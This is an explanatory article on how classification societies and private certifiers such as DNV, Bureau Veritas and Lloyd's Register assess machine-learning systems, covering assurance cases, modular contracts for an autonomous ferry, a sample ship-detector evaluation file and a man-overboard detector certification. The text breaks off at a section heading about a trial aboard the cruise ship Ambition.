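# Classification societies and private certifiers as assurers of AI-enabled systems

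## Who certifies technical systems, and why machine learning is hard to certify

Classification societies, notified bodies and commercial certifiers are organisations, most of them private, that check products or companies against written requirements and issue certificates. The company under inspection usually pays, and governments, insurers and customers rely on the result. Classification societies cover ships and offshore units, notified bodies cover products that need an outside assessment before EU law allows them on the market, and commercial certifiers cover almost anything that has a standard. All of them offer what engineers call assurance, which Andreas Hafver, a researcher at the Norwegian firm DNV, defines, following an international standard, as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved" (Hafver (2025), in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring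 av KI*).

These bodies now also certify systems that contain machine learning, software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. They developed their methods for steel, engines and conventional software, and those methods don't work well for machine learning.

### A hull, a pacemaker and a factory

Ship classification began in 1760, when underwriters at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to judge the ships that owners wanted them to insure. Its early registers graded each hull A, E, I, O or U and its equipment G, M or B, for good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the equipment letters, hence the expression "A1". This history comes from *Classification societies* (2022), by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), to which the large societies belong. Most societies have since dropped the grades and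 now treat a ship as either "in class" or out of it.

To certify the hull of a new cargo ship, a classification society first checks the design plans against its own published rules. Its surveyors then monitor construction in the yard, visit the steel and engine makers, and attend the sea trials. If the results satisfy the society, it issues a certificate of class. After delivery, the owner must submit the ship to periodic surveys. A surveyor may come aboard only once in twelve months and cannot examine the whole structure, so the survey samples the places where age, corrosion or stress make trouble likely. Between visits, the society depends on the owner to report damage.

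*Classification societies*, a page by the German flag administration, Deutsche Flagge, explains that the society does all of this on behalf of the shipowner. The same society often also inspects ships for the state. The country that registers a ship, its flag state, has a duty under the law of the sea to ensure the ship's safety, but many flag states lack the staff, expertise or worldwide reach to inspect their fleets. International conventions allow them to authorise a society to survey ships and issue certificates in their name. In this role, the society is called a "recognised organisation". It applies international and national law instead of its own rules, and it answers to the flag state.

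In practice the roles overlap. SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, requires ships to meet the structural rules of a recognised society or an equivalent national standard, so one survey of a hull can count for both purposes. When an IACS member withdraws class, it tells the flag state, which generally cancels the related statutory certificates too. The flag state remains responsible for the work it delegates. *International Quality Assessment Review Body (IQARB)*, a page from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, about a trial scheme for reviewing the societies, calls effective oversight of them the flag state's "sovereign right and duty".

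IACS has described the value of a class certificate in two ways that are hard to reconcile. *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022), a two-page IACS leaflet, says that long experience enables societies to "guarantee that ships sailing on our oceans today are safe". The association's longer paper of the same year says that societies "are not guarantors of safety of life or property at sea". The second statement fits the procedure better, because the society attests that the ship complied with its rules and does not control how the crew runs the ship between surveys.

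In the EU, a notified body rather than a regulator certifies a pacemaker before sale. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products under a particular law. When the European Commission (2012) proposed the present rules for medical devices, it explained that a manufacturer shows that a product meets legal requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment, and that a notified body takes part if the device is of medium or high risk. Pacemakers are in the highest risk class, so the notified body examines both the manufacturer's quality system and the technical and clinical file for the device itself. With the notified body's certificate, the manufacturer may apply the CE mark and sell the device across the EU. The certificate lasts five years, according to COCIR (2025), the trade association of the medical imaging industry. During that time,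 the manufacturer must submit any substantial change to the notified body for review.

The most common certificates are management-system certificates, which cover how an organisation works, not the quality of its products. For example, a factory that wants to show customers it controls its work can hire a commercial certifier to audit it against ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes the standard but does not issue certificates. The auditors read the factory's procedures, interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the procedures. A certified factory can still make a faulty valve, provided it follows its procedures for dealing with faulty valves.

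The same firms work in all three trades. DNV, founded in 1864, classes ships and offshore units, certifies management systems, assesses products and advises energy companies. According to Hafver, it has about 15,000 employees and 100,000 customers. Bureau Veritas, a French company, is also a classification society, a notified body and a certifier of management systems. Lloyd's Register, which grew out of the coffee-house committee, sold its management-system business, now called LRQA, in 2021. The German and Austrian TÜV companies began by inspecting steam boilers, and several of them are now notified bodies for medical devices. BSI is Britain's national standards body and also sells audits against standards. Other large classification societies include the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) and the Korean Register.

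### Who checks the checkers, and who pays

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines the trade's terms. Testing means determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure, as when a laboratory pulls a steel sample until it breaks and reports the load. Inspection means examining an object and deciding whether it conforms, using professional judgement if necessary, as when a surveyor looks at a weld and accepts it. Certification is a third party's statement that an object has met specified requirements. A third party is independent of the object's provider and has no interest in the object as a user. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

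Each kind of body has a standard of its own in the ISO/IEC 17000 series.

| Body | What it does | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | Measures characteristics | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection body | Examines items and judges conformity | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Management-system certifier | Audits how organisations work | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Product certifier | Certifies products, processes and services | ISO/IEC 17065 |
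| Certifier of persons | Certifies individual competence | ISO/IEC 17024 |
| Validation and verification body | Checks claims against evidence | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| Accreditation body | Assesses all of the above | ISO/IEC 17011 |

In March 2026, ISO published a new edition of the standard for inspection bodies that reduced their categories of independence from three to two, "Type A" and "Type non-A" (ISO, 2026).

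The chain is simplest for the factory, which pays the certifier to audit it. The certifier pays a national accreditation body to assess and monitor it. UKAS in Britain accredits BSI, COFRAC in France accredits Bureau Veritas, and Norwegian Accreditation accredits DNV. Governments recognise the accreditation bodies, which are funded largely by fees from those they accredit, though some also receive public money. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards organisations, describes accreditation as "the last level of public control". The national bodies have agreed to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, so that a buyer in one country can accept a certificate from another. Since 1 January 2026, a single organisation, Global ACI (2026), has administered this agreement in place of two older organisations.

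The pacemaker's manufacturer pays the notified body. A national authority designates and monitors that body, often with accreditation as part of the evidence. The ship's owner pays the classification society, even for surveys the society carries out on behalf of the flag state. Flag states authorise societies, and IACS runs its own quality scheme, which every member must pass.

The inspected party therefore pays the inspector at every link in the chain, while the passengers, patients and customers who depend on the certificate pay no one directly. This arrangement is newer than the trade itself. The underwriters of 1760 assessed ships because they would bear the losses if the ships sank. ISO would now call that a second-party assessment, meaning one made by people with a user's interest in the result. The European Commission calls conformity assessment "a service to manufacturers in an area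 of public interest", and manufacturers may choose any notified body with the right designation.

Lawmakers have tried to limit the risk that certifiers will favor the clients who pay them. The European Union's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), prohibits tying assessors' pay to the results of their assessments, and an assessor who used to work for a client may not assess that client for three years. These rules constrain individual assessors more than the firm, which still has an incentive to keep the client. The Brumadinho dam collapse and an experiment with auditors in Gujarat give some evidence of how payment by the inspected party affects inspections.

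Classification societies also grow close to the companies they certify by advising them. Yongsok Lee, head of the Korean Register, told the trade magazine *The Maritime Executive* in 2026 that his society was moving from "technical gatekeeper" to "proactive technical partner" over a ship's whole life. The article, by Fuhrmann, in *Who Rules the Future?*, welcomes the shift and calls the societies "embedded collaborators". New technology is a good reason for the shift, since a society can hardly write rules for autonomous ships without working with the people who build them. But the society may then have to judge a design it helped to shape.

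### What machine learning changes

A surveyor who measures a hull plate can compare it with an approved drawing. Engineers can similarly check conventional software against a specification, which states what the program should do, by tracing its requirements through the design to the code and the tests. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains why this tracing fails for machine learning. Developers can usually describe the task only at a high level, for example that the system should find people in an image. They then gather examples, and a training algorithm fits a model to them. The training data in effect become the specification, and it is hard to show that the examples match what the designer meant. Adelard also points out that the lack of a complete specification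 is inherent, because if someone could write down the right output for every possible input, they could probably build the function without AI.

The same property makes errors hard to repair. A shipyard can replace a cracked plate without changing the rest of the hull. But to correct a model, developers change the data or the algorithm and usually retrain it, which can alter its behaviour on inputs it previously handled well.

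When certifiers cannot fully check a product, their established practice is to examine the developer's process. CEN-CENELEC gives medical software as an example. Because nobody can test software exhaustively, notified bodies under the older EU directives expected makers of software devices to submit their entire quality system for assessment. The current regulations allow other routes, but CEN-CENELEC knows of no maker of such devices that uses them. Adelard doubts that this approach carries over to machine learning. Following good practice builds confidence in ordinary software because engineers have learned over many years which steps prevent faults and which steps find them. Machine learning developers still work largely by experiment, their methods change quickly, and even a well-run project has no step at which someone can read a trained model and remove the faults. If Adelard is right,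 certifiers of machine learning lose the specification and also much of the assurance they would otherwise get from examining the process.

Testing remains, but a machine learning model that passes a test may still fail on similar inputs. An engineer who has loaded a steel beam with ten tonnes and then with twenty can be confident that it will hold fifteen. Adelard, however, describes the output of a typical model as a "poorly behaved function of the inputs", so two correct answers give no assurance about a case between them. Testers also cannot cover every case, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms.

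Statistical testing offers a partial solution. A system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. If a system passes 3,000 such tests without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases. The claim holds only if the tester drew the cases at random from the conditions in which the system will operate. Tests on 3,000 images from clear days, for example, cannot establish a failure rate in fog. A certificate based on such tests must therefore precisely define the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system should work safely), and someone has to notice when the system leaves it.

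Fuhrmann makes a related point about ships, where class rules developed around deterministic systems and AI-driven decisions are "probabilistic rather than predictable". This wording is a little loose, because many trained models give the same output for the same input every time, and Adelard accepts that their failures are in principle systematic. Engineers treat the failures as random because they cannot predict which inputs will cause them.

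Even a sound test result can go out of date. DNV (2023) gave this as a reason for the recommended practices for industrial AI that it announced in October 2023. Mechanical and electrical systems degrade over years, DNV wrote, whereas AI-enabled systems "change within milliseconds". A conventional DNV certificate, normally valid for three to five years, "could be invalidated with each collected data point".

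DNV made this statement while launching a product, and it is literally true only of models that go on learning in operation, where each new data point can change the behaviour that the certifier examined. Adelard considers such systems infeasible to assure in most cases, since the developer would have to show that every possible change is safe, and it confines most of its analysis to models that stop learning before deployment. Freezing a model this way keeps new data from changing it, but does not keep the data itself from changing. A new camera, another type of vessel or a different group of patients may produce inputs unlike any that the tests covered. This is one form of drift, a change over time in the input data or in a model's behaviour that can make earlier test results invalid.

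Developers also replace frozen models with better ones. Certifiers already deal with changes through periodic ship surveys and notified bodies' reviews of device modifications, and these procedures work well when a change affects only one part of the system. According to Adelard, however, changing a model means repeating all of the testing and usually the whole training process, so a supplier that issues monthly updates would need the equivalent of a new assessment each month. DNV proposes carrying out assurance continuously, or at least as often as the system changes. A certifier that did this would sell a service that lasts as long as the system runs and includes access to its data, instead of the certificate with an expiry date that it sells now.

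## How DNV and Bureau Veritas assess a machine-learning component

DNV and Bureau Veritas have each published guidance on how to assess systems that contain machine learning. DNV's recommended practice, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023), explains how to build an argument that such a system deserves trust. Bureau Veritas' guidance note, *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025), lists 18 documents that the companies behind a system should submit for review.

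### How DNV builds an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence and stated assumptions. The idea spread after fire and explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The public inquiry concluded that operators should present their safety assessment as a "safety case" and update it regularly and after any major change.

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) describes how DNV's researchers build an assurance case. They start with a claim, such as "this ferry avoids collisions", and choose a strategy for supporting it, such as simulation. They then write a justification, which explains why that strategy is valid in the circumstances, and attach the results as evidence. A claim may also rest on smaller claims with their own strategies and justifications,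 so a large case forms a tree.

Ten thousand simulated crossings without a collision support the claim about the ferry only if the simulator reproduces the traffic in the real harbour. The justification for believing that it does is easy to leave out, but McGeorge and Glomsrud write that unless it is stated, the validity of the conclusion "remains undefined".

Under DNV-RP-0671, the assessor begins with the stakeholders, including bystanders as well as builders and users, and works out what each needs from the system. Their interests can conflict. Hafver's example is accuracy and privacy, since a developer may need more personal data to make a model more accurate. DNV expects the parties to negotiate such trade-offs openly and record the outcome as requirements.

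Next, the assessor models the whole system, not just the machine-learning component. *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a summary of the practice in the magazine Operations Engineer, explains that DNV distinguishes an AI component, which performs one task, from the AI-enabled system that relies on it. The harm a component can do depends partly on its agency, meaning its authority over people and other components and its freedom to act without supervision. A vessel detector that marks ships on the captain's screen is less dangerous than the same detector connected to the rudder, although it makes the same errors. DNV does not assume that less agency is always safer, because software sometimes does a task better or faster than a person.

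The assessor derives claims and requirements for the particular case from the stakeholders' needs and the system model, then gathers evidence for them. DNV therefore sets no single pass mark for all vessel detectors. The assessor does not have to be a certifier. DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, a web page about the practice, invites any organisation that develops, sells, operates or depends on AI to use the practice, so a company that announces it has followed DNV-RP-0671 may have written and judged the argument itself.

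### Splitting a ferry into modules

*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public example of this approach. The team, from DNV, the ferry technology company Zeabuz and the Norwegian university NTNU, studied how a small autonomous passenger ferry avoids collisions while crossing. They used a related DNV framework called Assurance of Digital Assets, whose steps are much the same as those in DNV-RP-0671.

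The team mapped the ferry's surroundings, listed the stakeholders and analysed what could go wrong. From this they derived one main requirement, that the ferry must keep a minimum distance from any obstacle by changing its speed along a fixed path. They found that the motion planner, the software that decides where the ferry should go next, could break this requirement by issuing no instruction or by giving the wrong speed, position or heading. For each failure, they looked for causes in the planner itself, the operator's settings, the information about the surroundings and the machinery that moves the ferry.

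DNV first tried to write a single assurance case for the ferry's safe navigation, but this proved practically impossible, according to *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025). The argument needed too many claims with too many connections between them, and the companies responsible for different parts did not necessarily want to share details with one another.

They therefore gave each part of the system an "assurance contract", an idea from software engineering. A contract is a pair *K* = ({*A*₁, …, *Aₙ*}, *G*), where the *A*s are assumptions about everything outside the part and *G* is what the part guarantees. The part satisfies its contract if *G* holds whenever all the assumptions hold. The ferry's contracts, in simplified form, are as follows.

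| Part of the ferry system | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Person or system that configures the ferry | None stated | The route and minimum distance are valid |
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour expected at this location | Data on obstacles and on the ferry itself are accurate enough |
| Motion planner | The settings are valid, the data are accurate enough and the ferry moves as instructed | The next instruction keeps the ferry in a safe state |
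| Dynamic positioning, which controls the thrusters | It receives an instruction | The ferry moves as instructed, accurately enough |

The assessor can now examine the parts one at a time, asking whether a guarantee could fail even though all its assumptions are true. The connections between parts need a separate check. Suppose the supplier of the situational awareness software guarantees each obstacle's position to within ten metres, but the planner assumes it is accurate to within five. The ferry could then hit an obstacle even if both products had passed their own tests.

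Contracts also limit the work that follows an update. If a developer retrains the vessel detector, the detector needs new evidence, but the arguments for the planner and the thrusters remain valid as long as the new detector gives the same guarantee. This partly answers Adelard's objection that every change to a model means repeating all of the testing, since only the model itself needs its full set of tests again.

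The weakest step in the method is listing the assumptions. McGeorge and Glomsrud accept that nobody can be sure the list is complete without strong knowledge of the technology. For machine learning, the difficult entry in the table is the one about obstacles, which is effectively an assumption that the ferry will meet the kinds of objects its developers expected. A kayak towing an inflatable raft, for example, might violate that assumption without anyone noticing.

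Glomsrud and colleagues also stopped before the testing, so they published a plan for an argument about the ferry, with most of the evidence still to come. Their contracts require data "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy" but give no figure. They left three questions to later research: how a contract should determine which situations to simulate, how to turn a guarantee into a numerical test, and how closely the simulator must match reality.

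### When the evidence is strong enough

An assessor with a complete argument still has to decide whether to believe it. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, propose marking every claim as true, false or uncertain. To count a claim as true or false, the assessor needs strong knowledge, which has to meet four conditions:

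- The evidence points consistently in one direction, there is enough of it, and someone has actively looked for evidence against the claim.
- Its interpretation is clear and uncontroversial.
- It comes from a trusted source with no conflict of interest, or a trusted party without such a conflict has verified it.
- The method behind it is a recognised one, correctly applied, or independent experts have judged it suitable.

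If the justification for a step is doubtful, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the evidence. The authors give the example of software that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. Its developer wants to claim that it performs as well as a human expert who inspects the structure up close. The software finds cracks in a set of test images about as often as experts looking at the same images, which the authors treat as strong evidence. But nobody has ruled out that experts would find more cracks on the actual structure than in photographs of it, so the main claim remains uncertain.

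Many engineers would rather attach a probability to each claim. Hafver and colleagues show how to do that with their rule. If *A* is the evidence-based argument, *B* its justification and *C* the conclusion, then

P(*C*) = P(*A*)P(*B*) + 0.5(1 − P(*B*)).

If the argument has a 95% chance of being right and the justification has a 50% chance, the result is 0.725. The authors advise against using such numbers because they look more precise than the knowledge behind them. Here, the 50% might only mean that nobody has checked the justification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take the opposite view in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, which presents a way to calculate probabilistic confidence that they call "simple, systematic and sound". Numbers can also help a buyer choose between two imperfect systems when three-valued logic returns "uncertain" for both.

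Under the proposal, an assessor who cannot settle a doubt about a claim may treat the claim as an assumption if someone can enforce it, if someone can detect when it stops being true, or if it is reasonable to demand that somebody else control it. The last option is a loophole, because it could let a developer pass the hardest problem to the crew. Hafver and colleagues say they have not yet tested the method on real cases.

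The condition that a party with no conflict of interest check a developer's own test results is awkward for the industry, because the obvious candidate is a certifier that the developer pays. The paper does not discuss whether such a certifier qualifies. DNV also has an investment arm that, according to DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance*, invests in start-ups focused on trust in AI. If those start-ups sell testing tools, DNV might one day have to judge evidence produced with a tool from a company it partly owns.

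### DNV's companion practice and the 2026 position paper

DNV-RP-0671 covers whole systems, while a companion practice, DNV-RP-0665 (dated October 2023 in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec), covers the machine-learning application itself. DNV's *AI training course* outlines the companion practice. Users determine how complex their application is and which requirements apply. The requirements apply from planning through operation and cover performance, robustness, transparency, security, privacy, fairness and human oversight. Other DNV practices cover data quality, sensors and digital twins (computer models of physical equipment).

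For a ship with a trained vessel detector, a company could use DNV-RP-0671 to work out what the detector must guarantee and DNV-RP-0665 to produce the evidence that it does. DNV-RP-0665 also has requirements on the maturity of the organisation that builds the application, which DNV-RP-0671 does not cover.

In March 2026, DNV published a position paper, also under the title *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. DNV (2026) listed its four foundations: a model of the entire system, a modular approach to risk, arguments that link claims to evidence, and continuous assurance. All four were already part of the 2023 approach. The main addition is a connection to MLOps, the tools and routines developers use to retrain, release and monitor models. On its summary page for the paper, DNV states that suitable assurance methods already exist but will only be effective for AI if companies combine them with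 such routines.

MLOps routines can reveal drift that undermines an assurance case. Suppose the case for a vessel detector assumes that fog is rare. If the monitoring software counts foggy hours, it can alert the assessor when that assumption stops being true. Without monitoring, the change could go unnoticed until the next audit. DNV's announcement therefore calls for real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence.

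The paper also widens the meaning of "system". When DNV launched the paper, it argued that people should think of a robotaxi as more than a car. McGeorge and Glomsrud had made the same point in 2025, citing an example from Koopman and Widen, who noted many incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. A robotaxi may be safe for its passengers and nearby traffic and still endanger someone waiting for an ambulance. The robotaxi's contract therefore needs a further guarantee, such as staying out of emergency lanes.

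### Bureau Veritas' file of 18 documents

Bureau Veritas asks for a file rather than an argument. It divides the work of compiling the file between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who adapts and operates it. One company may fill both roles.

| Part of the file | Documents |
|---|---|
| Operational description | Operational context; functional analysis; human oversight and automation; roles and responsibilities |
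| Risk management | Risk assessment; mitigation layers; bias assessment; impact assessment; plans for reassessment |
| Data | Collection; preprocessing |
| Model development | Design; evaluation |
| System development | Validation; technical environment; implementation |
| Operation | Monitoring; maintenance |

The rest of the file builds on the operational context, which describes the system's purpose, how people might misuse it, how it should behave when something fails, and its operational design domain. The companies then grade each task by its degree of automation, from A0, where the system takes no action, to A4, where it acts alone and informs the operator only in an emergency. A second scale grades human oversight, and a matrix shows which levels of automation and oversight are compatible.

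For each risk, the file should list the causes, consequences and safeguards. If the companies decide against a safeguard, they should record why. They should also document every dataset's origin, owner and possible biases, and keep training examples out of the test data.

The provider evaluates the model on eight dimensions, including performance, robustness, security and explainability. The deployer then validates the complete system with real operating data. This stage includes trials at sea, simulated failures and tests of whether an operator can stop the system. Once the system is in service, the deployer logs its behaviour, reports faults to the provider and documents every update.

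### The navigation example

Most sample entries in NI692 describe an imaginary ship that navigates itself in international waters under human supervision. It detects other vessels with cameras, radar and lidar, avoids collisions and plans its route. Its operational design domain requires visibility of more than two nautical miles, data from at least 90% of its sensor coverage and no extreme weather within 200 nautical miles. The provider trained the detector on data that included 50,000 labelled images.

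The sample evaluation report contains these scores:

| Measure | Required | Result | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | 0.90 | 0.905 | Not given | Not given |
| Overlap between predicted and true boxes | 0.75 (mean) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy under adversarial perturbation | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy on inputs unlike the training data | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

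The figures are illustrative. Bureau Veritas does not require a real detector to reach 0.90, and a provider may choose other measures and thresholds if it justifies them. The example still shows how much a file of this kind can leave unresolved even when every entry passes.

An accuracy of 0.905 means the detector gets almost one prediction in ten wrong. Accuracy gives equal weight to missed ships and false alarms, though only a missed ship is likely to cause a collision. A provider could report the rate of missed ships separately, but NI692 does not require this.

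The margin over the threshold is also very small. To be 95% confident that the true accuracy is above 0.90, the provider would need about 9,300 test images, the size *n* at which 1.645 × √(0.905 × 0.095 / *n*) falls below 0.005. A fifth of the 50,000 would be enough if the images were independent, but pictures from the same voyage tend to resemble one another and so provide less information. The evaluation report need not include the number of test cases or a confidence interval, so a reviewer might not be able to tell whether a result of 0.905 reflects a true accuracy above 0.90 or chance.

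The box scores measure how precisely the detector locates a ship in an image. The provider divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. If the boxes are the same size and the predicted one is shifted sideways by 14% of its width, the score is 0.75. At 18%, it falls to the example's minimum of 0.69.

For the adversarial test, the provider slightly changes an image's pixels in the direction most likely to cause an error. In this row and the rows for box overlap and unfamiliar inputs, the mean passes but the lowest score is below the threshold. Only the overlap threshold is explicitly set for the mean. In its comments, the provider treats the mean as decisive for the other two as well, but a stricter reader could mark both as failures.

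Bureau Veritas does not define the groups behind the lowest scores. Accuracy on a single image can only be 0 or 1, so a minimum of 0.83 must be the score for a batch of images, a test run or a type of condition. It is mostly noise if it comes from the worst of several random batches, but if it is the score for night images, the ship has a problem every night.

The override tests measure the system's response from the moment the operator acts, so they leave out the time someone takes to notice that something is wrong. The deployer requires a response within one second, and the slowest in the sample test takes 0.95 seconds, during which a ship at 12 knots travels about six metres. If the crew needs 30 seconds to notice a vessel the system has missed, the ship travels about 185 metres before the operator acts. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van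 der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a DNV report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, warns that software may raise no alarm when it meets a situation it was not trained for, and that the more capable and complex a system becomes, the less reliably people can monitor it.

NI692 also includes a sample log from an hour in service. In heavy rain, noise on the radar triggers a false collision warning and the crew switches to manual control. All the runtime scores for that hour are nevertheless within their limits. The highest error rate is 0.07 against a maximum of 0.08, and the lowest confidence is 81% against a minimum of 80%. If "error rate" means the share of wrong predictions, the detector's 0.095 on the test data would exceed the limit for use at sea. The example does not explain how the ship would measure its errors in service, where nobody is labelling the images.

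The deployer proposes the runtime limits, but Bureau Veritas may question or reject them. Its guidance gives a maximum error rate of 0.3 as an example of a limit the society might find insufficient. The guidance has no equivalent clause for the thresholds in the provider's evaluation report.

### The same ship as a DNV-style argument

An assessor following DNV's approach would start with a claim about the ship, for example that it keeps a safe distance from other vessels whenever it operates within its design domain. That claim depends on at least three smaller claims, and Bureau Veritas' sample file contains evidence for two of them.

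| Claim | Evidence in the sample file | What must also be true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector reports other vessels in time | Accuracy of 0.905 and mean overlap of 0.77 | The test images resemble the traffic and light the ship will meet | Uncertain |
| The planner keeps a safe distance despite the detector's errors | None on distances kept | The planner allows for a detector that is wrong almost one time in ten | Uncertain |
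| The crew takes over if the system fails | Override within 0.95 seconds | The crew notices the failure in time | Uncertain |

By the rule of Hafver and colleagues, the main claim is uncertain too, although the file reports a pass on every test.

The doubt about the detector comes from facts in three different documents. According to the sample data record, the provider gathered most of the images in daylight, and a second dataset contains few small vessels. The sample model description mentions lower accuracy in poor light. Yet the operational context allows the ship to sail by day and night. A careful reviewer could connect these facts, but the format doesn't require it, whereas an assurance case needs a justification at this point.

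NI692's example supports this. In its sample maintenance report, dated two weeks after the log, the developer has retrained the detector to find small vessels at night and in moderate fog, citing feedback from operators. This weakness was already in the paperwork before the fictional crew found it at sea.

A checklist can cover issues that a developer may overlook. The writer of an assurance case chooses its claims, so a developer who never thinks about data rights will not address them, whereas Bureau Veritas asks every applicant about them. In the example, part of the development data is licensed only for non-commercial use, which a reviewer of a commercial navigation system would presumably question. The fixed list also makes it more likely that someone will check for overlap between training and test data, or for missing logs after an incident. Because the files share a format, they are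 easier to compare than assurance cases with different structures.

The methods also differ in what they require after the detector is retrained. Under NI692, the deployer evaluates and validates the new version and reassesses its risks, but the system needs a new approval only if the change affects the operational context. The ship in the example was already allowed to sail at night, so the new detector might enter service without another approval. In a DNV-style case, the new detector would need new evidence, and the assessor would check again that its guarantee matches the planner's assumptions.

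Neither method would reliably catch a danger that nobody imagined. If no one thought of unlit fishing nets, the test data will contain no images of them and no contract will include an assumption about them. Searching for counter-evidence and running trials at sea improve the odds of finding such a danger, but both depend on where people decide to look.

### Limits of scope and public use

NI692 excludes language models (the kind of model behind chatbots), AI that follows hand-written rules, systems that the EU's AI Act prohibits, and cybersecurity, for which Bureau Veritas has separate rules. It gives no reason for excluding language models, but its method would be hard to apply to them, because a chatbot may receive a question on any subject and many questions have no single correct answer. With a ship detector, by contrast, the provider can count mistakes, since a ship is either in the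 picture or not, and the operational context can state where the detector will work.

DNV's scope statement contains no such exclusion, and the practice lists customer-support chatbots as an example of AI-enabled systems. But the ferry and the crack detector each perform one narrow task, so they show little about how an assessor would write contracts for a model with thousands of uses.

NI692 also excludes the integration of a machine-learning system into a larger one. This exclusion matters for ships because a detector's errors become dangerous through their effects on the planner, the rudder and the crew. The guidance calls for the deployer to test compatibility with the broader system, but it does not cover assessment of that system as a whole. DNV's practice is strongest on integration.

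DNV-RP-0671 does not cover the management systems and work processes of the organisations involved. DNV sells a separate assessment of a company's AI capability, and other certifiers audit AI companies against management standards. The exclusion still matters because the method relies on continuous updating. Even if an assurance case is sound on the day of the assessment, the company has to maintain it.

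Few uses of either method are public. In its 2026 announcement, DNV mentions work with companies but names none, and in his November 2025 presentation, Hafver listed limited experience among the challenges of assuring AI. DNV points out that a British government portfolio of AI assurance techniques includes DNV-RP-0671, but such a listing does not record an assessment. On its *Maritime Machine Learning Systems* page, Bureau Veritas offers approvals in principle for maritime software but does not name a system that it has assessed under NI692. DNV's separate class notations for autonomous ships have a longer public record. No published results show whether systems assessed under DNV-RP-0671 or NI692 fail less often than others.

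## Lloyd's Register's test of a man-overboard detector

In April 2026, Lloyd's Register certified ZOE, a camera system that uses machine learning to detect people falling from ships. The certificate is based on a trial at sea, in which testers simulated falls and counted how many the system detected. DNV and Bureau Veritas, by contrast, assess such systems mainly through arguments and documents.

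Zelim, a maritime safety company in Edinburgh, makes ZOE. Its first cruise client was Ambassador Cruise Line, which agreed in March 2025 to have the system fitted to its 1,200-passenger ship Ambition, according to MarineLink's *Zelim Signs First Cruise Line Client for its Man Overboard Detection System* (2025). ZOE's daylight and infrared cameras watch the sides of the ship. Its software looks for a falling person, alerts the crew and then tracks the person in the water. Zelim trained it on a dataset with more than 9.5 million labelled objects.

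Crews often learn too late that someone has fallen overboard. Mike Collier, who worked on overboard detection at the cruise company Carnival, says in Travel Weekly Asia's *Safety at sea* that hours can pass before anyone raises the alarm. A letter from four members of the US Congress, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023), cites industry data showing 212 overboard incidents on cruise ships between 2009 and 2019 and 48 successful rescues.

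Since 2010, US law has required cruise ships to have technology that can photograph or detect people who fall overboard, but only "to the extent that such technology is available" (GovInfo). Ship Technology's *Setting international standards* attributes slow installation to this condition. A certificate makes it harder for a cruise line to argue that no adequate detector exists, so Zelim had a strong commercial reason to get its detector certified.

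### What the standard requires

ISO 21195, *Ships and marine technology* (2020), covers man-overboard detection systems that work without passengers or crew wearing a device. The detection zone must surround the whole ship, lie at or below the lowest open area from which someone could fall, and extend at least eight metres outwards. When the software detects a possible fall, a crew member must review the event and decide whether it is real. The crew also records the cause of each false alarm.

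Testing has three phases. The first two cover the equipment's technical requirements and its performance in a controlled environment. For the third, the maker installs the system on a working ship and monitors it over a long period. A maker may run the tests itself if an accredited laboratory or a classification society approves them.

*MARSS successfully completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing*, a Marine Business News article about the rival manufacturer MARSS, gives the minimum detection rate as 95%, with an average of fewer than one false alarm a day. Travel Weekly Asia also gives 95%, but the two reports are not independent, because Travel Weekly Asia relied on Collier, who then worked for MARSS and is now Zelim's sales director. Zelim announced only that ZOE exceeded the minimum. To confirm the pass mark, a passenger would have to buy the full standard from ISO.

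Neither article explains whether 95% is the share of falls detected in the test or a detection rate that the test must establish with some level of confidence. In a small trial, detecting 95% of falls would not be strong evidence that the true rate is that high.

Manufacturers helped write the standard, along with cruise lines, classification societies and regulators. It is normal to involve manufacturers, since they know the technology best, but the 95% requirement may reflect what their products could achieve in 2020 as much as what passengers need.

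### Ninety days aboard Ambition

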